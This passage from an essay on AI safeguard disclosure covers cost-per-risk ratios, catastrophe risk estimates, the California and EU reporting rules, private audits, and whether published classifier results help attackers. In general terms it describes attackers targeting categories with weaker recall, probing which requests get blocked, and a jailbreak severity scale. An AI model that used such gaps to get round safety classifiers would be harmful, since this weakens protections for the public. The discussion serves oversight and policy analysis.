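|---|---|---|
| Harmless: Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Dangerous: writing working exploits for an old version of Firefox | 98.0% | No separate score |

Anthropic left out the fourth score because Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. That is sensible, but a reader who wants to know how much capability the safeguards withheld has to find Opus 4.8's result in another document. Benchmark results for Fable 5 alone, such as those in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, contain only the right-hand column.

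### Cost per unit of risk reduced

With cost and protection side by side, it is tempting to divide one by the other:

cost per unit of risk reduced = C / (R₀ − R₁)

Here C is the cost of the safeguard, and R₀ and R₁ are the risks without it and with it. The ratio works well for common harms such as spam, where a company can count the cases a filter stops. The company can then compare two filters and first improve the one with the lower cost for the protection it provides.

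For rare catastrophes, the denominator is tiny and uncertain. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that each capable group had a 1–10% chance of trying to build a new kind of biological weapon. An attempt had a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon had a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range thezvi quotes.

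Now suppose that a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves this risk (both figures are invented):

| Risk without the safeguard, per decade | Reduction per year | Cost per catastrophe prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.1 percentage points | $50 billion |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.00025 percentage points | $20 trillion |

The same report puts the expected damage from a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe like COVID-19 at hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies tens of trillions for the event itself. The same safeguard is therefore worth far more than it costs in one row and roughly breaks even in the other. thezvi thinks even the higher estimate is too low, which would make the safeguard a better value still.

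The ratio can also become meaningless by chance. Suppose three attacks in 1,000 succeed without a safeguard and two in 1,000 succeed with it. If one more attack had got past the safeguard, the measured reduction would be zero and the ratio infinite. If two more had, the ratio would be negative.

Recorded misuse is hard to use as a risk estimate. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that only one case of the misuse it had disrupted since December involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was an attempt at distillation. The low count could mean the safeguards work, Fable 5 had not been public long enough for more cases to appear, or nobody detected the other cases. If the safeguards kept the count low, it is a poor argument for removing them.

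The denominator can also change as other tools improve. In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic considers one that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Such a jailbreak would have been severe when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so blocking the same answer prevents almost no harm, while any false positives from the block hinder users as much as before.

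It is better to publish the cost and the risk reduction separately, each with its range and date. A company that needs a single number can report risk reduced per dollar instead of dollars per unit of risk reduced. Risk reduced per dollar falls smoothly towards zero as the benefit shrinks, and its denominator is the cost, which the company can measure well.

### What the law requires

According to Anthropic's system card, the company's compliance framework is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The California law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that makes a material change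 to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, but retuning a single classifier may not count as a material change.

Companies sign the EU code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories disclose more detail than the California law requires, but mostly to the EU's AI Office. For each model that could pose a systemic risk, they give the office a report on their safety measures and test results. They publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

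Both sets of rules are about danger, and neither requires a company to report false positives, over-refusal or lost performance on harmless work. A company can comply without publishing any of these measures, or can publish a fall in false positives without also reporting recall.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

The main objection to fuller reports is that they would help attackers. If a company revealed that its classifier catches 99% of requests for ransomware but only 80% of requests for hiding stolen data, attackers would know which to try first. Exact thresholds and examples of missed requests would help them even more. Anthropic says it removes passages from the public version of its roadmap partly for this reason and partly to protect its intellectual property. All its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete text.

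Publishing detailed results could help attackers, but they would learn little from an overall recall figure, the size of a test set or the date of a change. They can already learn a lot by sending requests and seeing which ones the system blocks.

Auditors can receive the sensitive details privately. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, did this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on private evidence. The review was about automated research, but the same arrangement would work for a classifier's test results.

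A weakness of private disclosure is that the company still decides what the auditor sees. METR based its later assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic. Companies can also withhold more than security requires. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the August risk report and called the model's criticisms fair. One was that the company had removed an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access, and it plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such access.

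For a change like the August biology update, the auditor could run the old and new classifiers on the same secret set of harmful requests and publish a one-sentence result, for example that recall fell by no more than half a percentage point on 3,000 requests. Attackers could do very little with that sentence, and readers could then compare the 85% with the change in recall.
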